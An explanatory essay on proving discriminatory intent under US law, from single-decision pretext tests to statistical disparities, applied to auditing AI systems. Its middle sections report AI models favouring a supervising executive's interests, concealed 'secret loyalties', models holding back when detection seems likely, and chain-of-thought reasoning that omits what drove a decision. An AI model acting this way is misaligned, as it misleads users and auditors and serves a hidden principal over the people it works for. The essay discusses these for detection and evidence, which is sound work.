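# Proving biased intent from patterns and from individual decisions: discrimination law and its use for AI systems

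## What has to be proved, and why one decision rarely proves it

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies to treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex. The main American statute on discrimination at work is *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it, publishes the amended text. Six decades of lawsuits under the statute have produced much careful thinking about how to show that a decision-maker favoured a group when nobody admits to it and every decision came with a reason.

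Suppose a manager fills 300 posts over several years. For each post, the last two candidates are a man and a woman of about equal merit, and the manager writes down a sensible reason for the choice, such as more experience, a better interview or knowledge of the software. An outsider who reads any single file finds nothing wrong with it, but across all the files, men got 180 of the posts and women got 120.

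Both candidates were good enough in every file, so a preference could affect the choices without ever producing an indefensible appointment. This left room for discretion, which Selmi, in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021), calls a frequent vehicle for discrimination. Selmi notes that by the 1970s judges had begun to take judicial notice of the link, which means that they accepted it without asking for proof. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, compare hidden bias to a gambler's weighted die, which lands on six often enough for its owner to win more than the other players, but not every time. Because a fair die also lands on six sometimes, a single six doesn't show that the die is weighted.

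### Three theories of discrimination

American lawyers bring these claims under three theories, all defined in the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about the hiring of long-distance truck drivers. In the plainest, disparate treatment, the employer treats some people less favourably than others because of a protected trait, one that the statute names. The claimant must prove a discriminatory motive, though a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment alone.

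A pattern-or-practice claim is disparate treatment on a larger scale. The claimant has to prove that discrimination was the employer's "standard operating procedure", and a few sporadic acts are not enough. Disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), concerns a practice that is neutral on its face, such as a written test, but disadvantages one group more than others and lacks a business justification. On the traditional reading, the claimant does not have to prove motive.

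| Theory | What the claimant must prove | Usual evidence | Main defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | The employer treated someone worse because of a protected trait | Remarks, the treatment of similar people, weaknesses in the stated reason | A legitimate reason for the decision | Hiring, reinstatement or back pay; an injunction; damages |
| Pattern or practice | Discrimination was the employer's regular procedure | Statistics over many decisions, with individual accounts | The figures are wrong, too small to matter, or have an innocent explanation | An injunction and reporting duties; relief for individuals, usually after further hearings |
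| Disparate impact | A particular practice falls harder on one group | Success rates of each group under the practice | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | An order to stop or change the practice; back pay |

The same facts can support more than one theory of discrimination, but the theories have different defences. Under the EEOC text, an employer cannot defend against a charge of intentional discrimination by pleading business necessity. According to an editor's note in another EEOC copy of the statute, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 provided for compensatory and punitive damages in cases of intentional discrimination. A claimant who can prove intent therefore has a reason to do so even where the effect alone would be unlawful.

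In discrimination law, intent means that the protected trait was a reason for the decision. It does not require animus, or hostility towards the group. A manager who thinks well of women but hires men in the belief that clients prefer them still discriminates intentionally. Knowing that a rule will affect one group more than another is not intent. For example, an employer may foresee that a night-shift requirement will put off more women than men, but adopt it only because the machines run at night. Effect means the result of a decision, regardless of what anyone knew or wanted.

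The trait also does not have to be the only reason for the decision. Under Title VII, it is enough that the trait was a "motivating factor". This suits close calls, since the manager with three hundred files may sincerely have valued experience and also preferred a man when experience did not decide between the candidates. But if the employer can show that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court may still declare the violation, forbid its repetition and award legal fees, but it may not award damages or order the employer to hire the claimant.

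Lawyers still argue about the edges of the pattern theory. The statute gives pattern-or-practice suits to the government, and private claimants have used the same method of proof in class actions. *The Telltale Sign of Discrimination*, a law-review article that calls the theory "systemic disparate treatment", describes *The Telltale Sign of Discrimination*|

 of its title, a statistical imbalance, in terms of probability and of who holds the evidence. It also reports a dispute over whether a single claimant, outside any class action, may use the theory, and argues that such a claimant should be able to.

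### Burdens, and the weight of one decision

The term "burden of proof" covers both the burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court. The claimant begins with a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to require an answer from the other side. In an ordinary disparate-treatment suit, the employer answers by producing a legitimate reason, and the claimant must still persuade the court that the trait influenced the decision. The employer's burden at this stage is heavier in a disparate-impact suit, because the EEOC text requires the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity and defines that verb as meeting both burdens.

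Courts shift burdens to the employer partly because some facts make discrimination likely enough to call for an explanation, and partly because the employer holds the records and knows its own reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court gave both reasons in *Teamsters*. The standard of proof throughout is the ordinary civil one, a preponderance of the evidence, which means the court must find the claim more likely true than not.

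A single decision rarely meets that standard. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that an isolated rejection of a minority applicant does not show that race was the reason. The applicant must at least rule out the two most common legitimate reasons, a lack of qualifications and the lack of a vacancy. If the applicant does so and no other explanation appears, a court can infer discrimination, but the manager's files always contain another explanation.

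Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how little one file adds. Suppose that one manager in ten leans towards men, that a leaning manager picks the man in 60 per cent of close calls, and that a neutral manager picks him in 50 per cent. Before anyone opens a file, the odds that this manager leans are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, works here by multiplication:

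odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the manager leans ÷ chance of it if the manager is neutral)

Each man chosen multiplies the odds of a lean by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each woman chosen multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One appointment of a man therefore raises the probability of a lean from 10 per cent to about 12. A hundred appointments that split 60 to 40 raise it to about 45 per cent, so a lean is still less likely than not. Three hundred that split 180 to 120 raise it to about 98 per cent.

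The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is the background prevalence of the discrimination, and on the gap between the two kinds of manager, which is the strength of the statistical signal. *The Telltale Sign of Discrimination* uses both, along with the parties' access to evidence of intent, to test how far the pattern theory should extend. My invented manager is an easy case because the calculation allows for only two possibilities. If the men in the final pairs were slightly better at something the job required, a neutral manager might also have chosen them 60 per cent of the time, and the split would then not be evidence of bias.

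### Factions and secret loyalties

An AI system that ranks suppliers, summarises a debate or advises a minister also has to make close calls. It may have to rank three bids that are all adequate, or summarise a bill in two hundred words and leave out most of its consequences. Such a system could consistently favour one faction without giving any answer that a fair-minded expert would call wrong. A faction here is any party, person, company, state or movement whose interests a decision-maker might favour.

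*Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models recommended how much a fictional company should invest now for a later return. The recommendations leaned towards the personal interests of the supervising chief executive, although nobody had instructed the models to serve those interests. How much to invest is a typical judgment call, so a director who read only one recommendation would have little to object to. Because the company was fictional, the result shows that models can lean this way, but not how often they do so in real firms.

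A secret loyalty is an AI model's concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, its principal, while appearing to work normally. The principal might be a state, a corporation or an executive at an AI company. Definitions differ on whether somebody must have planted the disposition. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires that someone intentionally caused the model to advance the principal's interests, and that operators, auditors and users do not know. The shorter definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions only that the model favours the principal and that this is undisclosed. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* allows for accidental loyalties, for example when a badly designed reward function makes a model loyal to the chief executive during training.

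The broader sense is more useful for questions of evidence, because a model's outputs may look the same no matter who planted the loyalty, or if nobody did. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. Accepting that account would settle what the developer meant, but it would not change the model's answers.

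Secrecy matters as much as the bias itself. Emory and Grossman's weighted die does no harm in a classroom where the teacher has asked for sixes and everyone knows the die is weighted. Likewise, a company may openly instruct its model to recommend the company's own products, and customers can then discount the advice, which they can't do when the model's loyalty is undisclosed.

A loyal model need not behave the same way every time, either. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts loyalty with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker ties to a fixed trigger. An attacker who wants loyalty gives the model a goal and leaves it to select when to act. The model might act in one case and hold back in another where detection looks more likely. One possible result is subtly biased recommendations. Testers then have to separate systematic favouritism from noise,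 as the outsider does with the manager's three hundred files, but the model may also be able to detect which cases are tests.

### Methods of proof without the protection

Discrimination law protects listed traits. Title VII lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not political parties or companies. One clause of the EEOC text even says that an employer's action against a member of the Communist Party of the United States is not an unlawful employment practice. Some factions do overlap with the listed traits, since favouring a state can mean treating people differently by national origin, and a movement may be a religion. Other rules protect political affiliation in certain settings, including public employment. The law does not protect most factions, but its methods of proof can still be used to show bias for or against them.

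The law also applies to particular kinds of decision. Selmi argues that existing standards are adequate to evaluate algorithms, including opaque ones, and that algorithms will probably discriminate less than the people they replace. His examples come from employment, housing, lending and criminal justice, where the output is a decision about a person. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) accept that the old doctrines apply when a language model screens résumés, but object that much generated text does not correspond to any such decision. They add that small changes in a test can alter the measured bias, and that users can change a model's settings after testing.

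The two positions are compatible in the case of the résumé screener. Selmi's argument does not apply to a summary that opens with one party's case, because nobody has gained or lost a job because of it. An investigator who wants to count such summaries, as a court counts appointments, must first define what counts as one decision and how to tell which side each one favored.

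## Evidence from a single decision: comparators, stated reasons and pretext

Most people who sue an employer for discrimination know about only one decision, and perhaps about a colleague who got the job or kept it. The employer usually gives a respectable reason for the decision, so American courts let the claimant challenge that reason. If it turns out to be false, the court can ask what the employer was hiding. Lawyers call a stated reason that is not the real one a pretext.

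This approach catches employers who lie about their reasons. But a manager who favours men when candidates are closely matched may never have to lie, because the extra experience or better interview noted in each file was real.

### Three steps and one rejected mechanic

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, worked for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis until the company laid him off in 1964. He protested against the company by joining a "stall-in", in which drivers stopped their cars on the roads to the plant during the morning rush. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied and it turned him down. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court used his case to set out three steps for proving a motive without direct evidence such as an admission.

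Green first had to make a prima facie case by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that the company rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications. He could show all four. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) that this burden is "not onerous".

The company then had to state a legitimate reason, and it cited the stall-in. The Court accepted that an employer need not rehire someone who has taken part in unlawful acts against it.

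Finally, Green had to have a fair chance to show that the stall-in was a pretext. The Court suggested that he look for white employees who had done something comparably serious but whom the company had kept or rehired. Such an employee is a comparator, someone who is similar to the claimant in the relevant respects but outside the claimant's group. If the company had taken back a white mechanic who blocked the same road, blocking the road would not explain its refusal to take back Green, and race would become a more likely explanation. The Court also considered the company's earlier treatment of Green relevant, along with its general treatment of minority workers, including its employment statistics. Green lost when the case went back to the trial court.

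### When the court disbelieves the employer

*Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) settled how much the employer must do at the second step. A public agency said it had dismissed Joyce Burdine because she did not get along with her co-workers. The Supreme Court held that the agency bore only the burden of production, so it did not have to persuade the judge that it had acted on that reason. The claimant can persuade the court directly, with evidence that bias was the likelier motive, or indirectly, with evidence that the reason her employer gave is "unworthy of credence".

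That last phrase left open whether a claimant wins automatically by proving that the explanation is false. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that disbelief of the employer's explanation permits a finding of discrimination but does not compel it. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house, had lost his job, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge did not believe this reason but thought the real one might have been a personal grudge, which the employer had not put forward. Justice Souter objected in dissent that the rule would reward employers who lie, and that a claimant cannot be ready to disprove reasons nobody has given.

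Some lower courts then required claimants to prove that the employer's stated reason was false and also to bring separate evidence of discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that approach as a general rule in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age-discrimination case. The company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for keeping poor attendance records, and he produced evidence that his records were accurate. The Court held that a prima facie case and enough evidence that the employer's explanation is false can together support a verdict for the claimant. They are not always enough, for instance when the record conclusively shows a different, nondiscriminatory reason.

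A hypothetical example shows why the Court could allow this inference without requiring it. Suppose the prima facie case has brought the odds of discrimination to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent, and employers who discriminate give a false reason 80 per cent of the time. Employers who do not discriminate also give false reasons, to spare someone's feelings or to hide a favour to a friend. If they do so 20 per cent of the time, a false reason multiplies the odds by four, and the probability of discrimination rises to 67 per cent. If they do so 50 per cent of the time, it rises only to 44 per cent, which falls short of the civil standard. The weight of a false reason depends on how often employers who do not discriminate give one, and a judge has to estimate that from the facts of the case.

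### *Ames* and the argument over the test

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the agency that runs Ohio's juvenile prisons. In 2019 she wanted a management post, but the agency gave it to a lesbian woman. It then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her suit at the first step because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. She could have shown these with statistics, or with evidence that a gay person had made the decisions.

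The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra demand. Title VII protects "any individual", so the standard of proof cannot depend on which group the individual belongs to. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had discriminated. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), a briefing for Congress, reads the decision as rejecting doctrines that treat claims differently on the assumption that bias against some groups is less likely. In terms of Bayes' rule, a court may not use a lower prior probability of bias against people like Ames as a reason to demand more evidence from her.

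Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the result in *Ames* but criticized the three steps themselves. Part of his concurrence concerns summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any important fact. Courts use the three steps mostly at this stage, although the Supreme Court designed them for trials before a judge. A claimant facing summary judgment only has to show that a real dispute exists, whereas the three steps are worded in terms of proving facts by a preponderance of the evidence. Thomas also thought that the steps force judges to draw an artificial line between direct and circumstantial evidence, and that they have confused courts for fifty years.

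His objection about mixed motives matters most in close cases. At the pretext step, the claimant must show that the employer's legitimate reasons were not its true ones, although the statute requires only that the trait was a motivating factor. A judge who looks only for a false reason will miss the manager who valued experience and also preferred men. The majority in *Ames* did not address these criticisms, though it repeated in a footnote an older description of the framework as a "sensible, orderly way to evaluate the evidence".

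The test has survived so far. Thomas already wanted to reconsider it in March 2025, when he dissented from the Court's refusal to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton* (Thomas, 2025). After *Ames*, the justices declined to hear *Huber v. Westar Foods* in December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc*, 2025) and rejected a direct request to overrule the test in January 2026 (National Law Review, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*). They refused two more petitions on 5 October 2026. The National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026) still calls the test the predominant one at summary judgment.

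Change is coming instead from the federal appeals courts, each of which covers a region called a circuit. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* (2025) reports that the Fourth and Tenth Circuits have cited Thomas and Gorsuch in relaxing the pretext step. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit kept the test because its own precedents bound it, but two of the three judges added that the test was wrong "in more ways than one".

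In the Eleventh Circuit, claimants can also rely on a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. The judge considers all the evidence together and asks whether a reasonable jury could infer intentional discrimination from it. Judge Tjoflat (2025) reversed a ruling for an employer because the trial court had conflated this standard with the pretext analysis. The standard matters to claimants who have many small pieces of evidence, none of which disproves the employer's reason.

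### Why judgment calls escape

The method works poorly for close decisions partly because good comparators are scarce. In *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District*, Graves (2026) applied the Fifth Circuit's rule that a claimant must point to a similar employee outside the protected group whom the employer treated better "under nearly identical circumstances". The school district had dismissed Joe Bravo after six students complained of racially insensitive remarks in the classroom. Bravo, who is Mexican-American, argued that *Ames* had abolished the comparator rule. The court disagreed, and he lost at the first step because he could not name such an employee.

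Three months later, the Eleventh Circuit was more lenient in a case about two Black labourers whose supervisor dismissed them when they refused a drug test. A white colleague also refused and walked off the site, but the company paid him for the full shift and later took him back. According to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Reaffirms Holistic Review of Discrimination Claims at Summary Judgment* (2026), the court accepted the colleague's treatment as evidence even though he had a different job and had worked there longer.

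The drug test makes comparison fairly easy, because all three men did the same thing on the same day. Candidates for a senior post differ in dozens of ways, and the employer can point to any of the differences afterwards. A strict comparator rule then excludes nearly everyone, while a loose one admits people whom an unbiased employer might also have treated differently, so their treatment proves less. The Supreme Court said in *Burdine* that an employer may choose freely among equally qualified candidates as long as it does not use an unlawful criterion, but a hidden preference can most easily affect the outcome of such choices.

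Many courts also say that a mistaken or unwise reason is not a pretext if the employer sincerely believed it. In *Holloway*, Procter & Gamble had dismissed an employee for breaching its purchasing rules and putting about $215 of personal spending on a company card. He admitted the card charges but argued that one of the purchasing breaches was not a breach. The Fifth Circuit held that his alternative reading of company policy did not show pretext. Protecting sincere mistakes is sensible because Title VII does not forbid bad judgment, but sincerity does not rule out bias, since a supervisor who rates men as better leaders because of a stereotype may sincerely believe those ratings.

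Subjective criteria make both problems worse, as in the case of Clara Watson, a Black teller at a Texas bank with about 80 employees. She applied for four supervisory posts and lost each one to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment, and the supervisors who rejected her were all white. The trial judge found that she had a prima facie case, that the bank had a legitimate reason for each refusal, and that she had not shown that any of those reasons was a pretext.

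When the case reached the Supreme Court as *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that leaving promotions to the "unchecked discretion" of supervisors does not by itself suggest discrimination. In a small firm it may be reasonable, since the supervisors know the jobs and the candidates. But it does not follow, she added, that the supervisors always act without discriminatory intent. Even if lawsuits over intent caught every deliberate case, she wrote, "the problem of subconscious stereotypes and prejudices would remain". Someone at the bank had apparently told Watson that the teller's job involved a lot of money "for blacks to have to count". O'Connor thought such remarks might not prove intent but did suggest a lingering form of the problem Title VII was meant to address.

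A search for pretext can't find an unconscious stereotype because there may be no lie to expose. The supervisor who says that a candidate lacked presence believes it, and there is no record to check it against. The Court responded by letting claimants use the disparate-impact theory to challenge subjective systems by their effects. O'Connor noted that the bank's records might be too small for meaningful statistics, so this may not have helped Watson.

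The justices disagreed about how closely courts should examine such systems. O'Connor and three colleagues stressed that courts are generally less competent than employers to restructure business practices, and that many managerial jobs require qualities no standard test can measure. Justice Blackmun, writing for three justices, warned against letting an employer escape liability by offering vague, inoffensive-sounding criteria. Both points are fair, because tact and judgment matter in a manager, but an employer can cite them to justify almost any choice.

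### A model's stated reasons

A language model that ranks three suppliers can also explain its ranking, but it could explain a different ranking just as fluently, so it could easily meet the burden of production in *Burdine*. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text recorded what led to the answer, an investigator would have something close to a transcript of the manager's thoughts.

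Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, note that lawyers usually challenge automated decisions by their effects, because it is hard to ascribe intent to an algorithm. They add that some people have begun to consider disparate-treatment claims, since reasoning models seem to "verbalize" intent. There is a case for this, because courts cannot observe a manager's motives either and must infer them from what the manager said and did. A model's reasoning comes before its decision and no lawyer has edited it, so in some ways it resembles an internal memo more than a defence prepared for trial.

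The analogy holds only if a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Claude's explanations also tended to be longer when they omitted the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

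Karvonen and Marks's *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025) found a similar omission in hiring. When models screened résumés in realistic settings, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, but their written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had mattered. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues used an automated method to look for features that shifted a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. In six models deciding on job, loan and university applications, they found such effects for race and sex, and for features nobody had specified in advance, such as fluency in Spanish.

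A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that models almost always revealed a hint when they had to work through it step by step to use it. An elaborate plan to steer a ministry towards one supplier might therefore leave traces in the written reasoning. But a model can choose between two adequate bids without reasoning step by step, so it could favour one without mentioning the preference.

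Sceptics conclude that an unfaithful explanation can't show either that a model has a secret loyalty or that it doesn't. The first half of that claim is persuasive, because a false explanation reveals less about a model's motives than about a person's. *Reeves* allows a jury to infer discrimination from a false explanation because a person who gives one usually knows the truth and has a motive to hide it. A model may omit an influence without knowing about it or trying to hide it, and the models in the hint experiment often omitted harmless influences. An incomplete explanation is therefore weak evidence of a secret loyalty.

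The second half is also nearly right. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model favours a certain company in its rankings. Suppose also that a biased model would mention the company's interests in 25 per cent of its explanations, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint experiment, and that an unbiased model would never mention them. One explanation that doesn't mention them lowers the probability of bias from 10 per cent to about 8. The true reduction may be even smaller, because a model with a secret loyalty would have more reason to stay silent than one that had merely followed a hint.

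A model's admission that it considered something is more useful evidence than its failure to mention it. When Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering, users could see the searches, and so learned something they might not have learned from the answers alone. But a model can mention a consideration and then set it aside, or mention one that made no difference. An investigator can check whether the consideration mattered by running the same case again with only that fact changed, which no court could do with Percy Green's application.

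## Statistical disparities as proof of intent

A court can compare how an employer treated hundreds of people, even though it cannot rerun Percy Green's application with only his race changed. If the disparity between groups is large enough, American courts will infer that the employer intended it, even when nobody can disprove the employer's reasons for any single decision. The U.S. Supreme Court developed most of this method in 1977, in cases about truck drivers, grand jurors and schoolteachers.

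### The missing line drivers

T.I.M.E.-D.C. was a freight company with 51 terminals across the United States and Canada. Its line drivers hauled freight long distances between terminals. They earned more than the city drivers, who made local deliveries, and the servicemen, who looked after the trucks. The federal government sued the company for keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of the line-driver jobs. In *Teamsters*, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the figures for March 1971, shortly after the government filed its company-wide complaint. The opinion refers to Hispanic workers as "Spanish-surnamed."

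| Group | All employees | Line drivers | Share of the group in city or serviceman jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 314 (5%) | 8 (0.4%) | 83% |
| Spanish-surnamed | 257 (4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 78% |
| Everyone else | 5,901 (91%) | 1,815 (99.3%) | 39% |

All eight Black line drivers had joined after the litigation began. Before 1969, the company and its predecessors had regularly employed only one Black line driver, in Chicago in the 1950s. In Atlanta, where Black people made up 22.35 per cent of the metropolitan population, all 57 line drivers were white. If the company had picked them without regard to race from a pool that matched the metropolitan population, the chance of getting no Black drivers would have been 0.7765 to the power of 57, or about 1 in 1.8 million. The two Los Angeles terminals had 374 line drivers, none of whom were Black.

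The company objected that a city's population does not represent the pool of potential truck drivers. The government had not shown, for example, that minority residents lived near the terminals, or that enough of them had the age, health and skills for the work. The Court answered by comparing the company's own drivers. Those who already drove its city trucks wanted to work, could get to the terminal and could handle a truck. Of the white drivers, 62 per cent were line drivers, compared with 13 of the 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers, or 7 per cent. Some city drivers may have preferred to sleep at home, but that would explain the gap only if preferences differed enormously between the groups. This is the most persuasive comparison in the case, although lawyers more often remember the appeals court's remark, repeated by the Supreme Court, that the company's real difficulty was "the inexorable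 zero".

Witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents. George Taylor, a Black city driver in Los Angeles, asked about becoming a line driver in 1968, after a white colleague had moved up to that job. The terminal manager replied that there would be problems on the road with white people and that the company wasn't ready. Feliberto Trujillo, a dockman in Denver, applied to be a line driver in 1967, and a personnel officer told him he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano. The figures showed that something was keeping such men out of the better job, and these remarks showed that it was their race or ethnicity.

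The company admitted that its line drivers had been almost all white when Title VII took effect in July 1965, but said that low turnover had given it little chance to change this since. The Court thought this would have been a forceful argument from an employer that had stopped hiring. But the company had hired hundreds of line drivers between July 1965 and January 1969, and none of them was Black. The company also said that it hired only the best-qualified applicants, but the Court held that general assurances of good faith cannot rebut a showing of systematic exclusion. Although 16 of the 116 line drivers hired in 1971 were Black or Spanish-surnamed, this improvement did not undo the earlier violations.

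The Court agreed with the lower courts that discrimination had been the company's standard operating procedure. It gave the statutory words "pattern or practice" their ordinary meaning and quoted Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had told Congress that the denial of rights must be "repeated, routine, or of a generalized nature". At this stage the government does not have to show that every worker for whom it seeks relief was a victim, because the court decides that later. The employer can defeat the claim by showing that the government's proof is inaccurate or insignificant, for example because the imbalance dates from before the statute or because the employer made too few decisions to reveal a regular practice.

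The government lost its challenge to the seniority system. A city driver who became a line driver went to the bottom of the seniority list that determined the order of route choices and layoffs. This discouraged Black city drivers from transferring, and so preserved the effects of the earlier discrimination. The Court still upheld the rule, because Title VII protects genuine seniority systems and the company and the union had negotiated this one without a discriminatory purpose.

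### Why a large gap suggests a purpose

In a footnote in *Teamsters*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an employer who ignores race will normally end up, in time, with a workforce roughly like the community it hires from. A gross and long-lasting imbalance that nothing else explains is therefore evidence that race affected the hiring, even though Title VII does not require a workforce to mirror the local population.

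Statistical disparities can prove intent by elimination. A disparity can come from chance, from a difference between the groups that the employer may legitimately consider, or from decisions based on the protected trait. If a court rules out chance and legitimate differences, only the trait remains as a reason, which is enough to prove intent.

Arithmetic alone can test whether chance plausibly explains a disparity, but determining whether the groups differed in skill or interest requires evidence about the job and the applicants. Lawyers often argue about those differences using regression, a technique that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. A disparity is also evidence of the decision-makers' intent only if they could tell who belonged to which group. If an employer drew names blindly from a hat, even a huge imbalance would not be evidence that the person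 drawing preferred one group, although a court might want to know who chose the names in the hat.

### Counting grand jurors

A Texas jury convicted Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American, of burglary with intent to rape. He argued that Hidalgo County had kept Mexican-Americans off the grand juries that decide whether to bring charges. Under the state's "key man" system, a judge appointed three to five commissioners, who chose 15 to 20 residents as possible grand jurors. The judge then checked whether those people were literate and otherwise qualified. The commissioners had wide discretion and could easily recognise a Spanish surname.

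In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared the county's population, which was 79.1 per cent Mexican-American, with the 870 people summoned over 11 years. Only 339 of them, or 39 per cent, had Spanish surnames. To measure how far this was from what random selection would produce, the Court used the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when someone makes *n* independent draws and each has the same probability *p* of picking a member of the group:

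expected number = np

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p))

The standard deviation is the usual size of chance variation around the expected number. For the manager with 300 close calls between a man and a woman, n is 300 and p is 0.5, so the expected number of men is 150 and the standard deviation is 8.7. He chose 180 men, about 3.5 standard deviations more than expected.

For Hidalgo County, the expected number of Mexican-Americans is 870 × 0.791, or 688. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The actual number was 349 lower, a gap of about 29 standard deviations. The Court put the probability of such a shortfall by chance at less than 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>. It also checked the two and a half years under the judge who supervised the selection in Partida's case. Of the 220 people summoned in that period, 100 were Mexican-American. The expected number was 174, so the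 gap was more than 12 standard deviations.

The Court had to assume that the 1970 population share held for all 11 years, because the 1960 census had no separate figures. The assumption hardly matters with a gap this large. The shortfall would fall to three standard deviations only if Mexican-Americans had made up about 44 per cent of the county.

Chief Justice Burger made a better objection in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. He argued that the whole population was the wrong pool, because grand jurors had to be literate and 22.9 per cent of Spanish-surnamed residents over 25 had no schooling. The majority replied by recalculating with only those residents over 25 who had some schooling, of whom 65 per cent were Mexican-American. On that basis, the expected number of Mexican-American grand jurors is 566, and the shortfall is still about 16 standard deviations. But the majority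 did not want to rest its decision on data that no trial court had examined, and relied instead on the lack of any evidence that the commissioners had considered education when they drew up their lists.

An investigator can test an innocent explanation in this way, by changing p, only if somebody has measured the factor involved. The federal trial judge had suggested another explanation, which nobody had measured. He said that the commissioners came from the higher social classes and tended to pick people like themselves, while most Mexican-Americans in the county were poorer. A commissioner who listed his acquaintances could have left out most Mexican-Americans without thinking about ethnicity. The binomial calculation can't distinguish that commissioner from a prejudiced one, because both produce a list that differs from a random draw. The Supreme Court did not decide whether purely economic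 discrimination would have been enough for Partida to win.

Texas relied mainly on the fact that Mexican-Americans held many elected offices in the county. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were also Mexican-American. The Court ruled for Partida by five votes to four, refusing to presume that people will not discriminate against members of their own group.

### Choosing the pool

The Hazelwood School District, in suburban St. Louis, let each principal choose teachers with almost no guidance except to hire the most competent person. Qualities such as poise and voice counted heavily. The district hired its first Black teacher in 1969, and the federal government sued it in 1973. The trial judge was not troubled by the small number of Black teachers because only about 2 per cent of the pupils were Black.

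In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have compared Hazelwood's teachers with the qualified teachers in the area where the district could recruit. The general population had been an acceptable comparison group in *Teamsters* because many people can drive a truck or soon learn to, whereas far fewer are qualified to teach.

The Court also corrected the appeals court on which hiring decisions to count. Less than 2 per cent of Hazelwood's teaching staff was Black, but many of the staff had been hired before March 1972, when Title VII first applied to public employers. In the next two school years, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15, or 3.7 per cent, were Black.

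The parties disagreed about what to compare that figure with. In the city and county of St. Louis together, 15.4 per cent of teachers were Black. Hazelwood argued that the city school district distorted this figure by trying to keep its teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the share was 5.7 per cent. Justice Stevens noted in dissent that some other districts in the county had teaching staffs that were 10 per cent Black, so the table includes that figure too.

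| Black share of the pool | Expected Black hires out of 405 | Standard deviation | Shortfall with 15 hired, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 41 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 15.4% | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The 15 hires look unremarkable when compared with the smallest pool but strongly suggest discrimination when compared with the largest. If the pool were 6.1 per cent Black, the shortfall would already be two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose a pool. Among other things, he was to consider whether the city's policy had already affected the 1970 census figures, and whether it had drawn away teachers who might otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. Records of the actual applicants would have been better evidence than any census figure, but the parties disagreed about whether the existing records showed how many applicants were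 Black.

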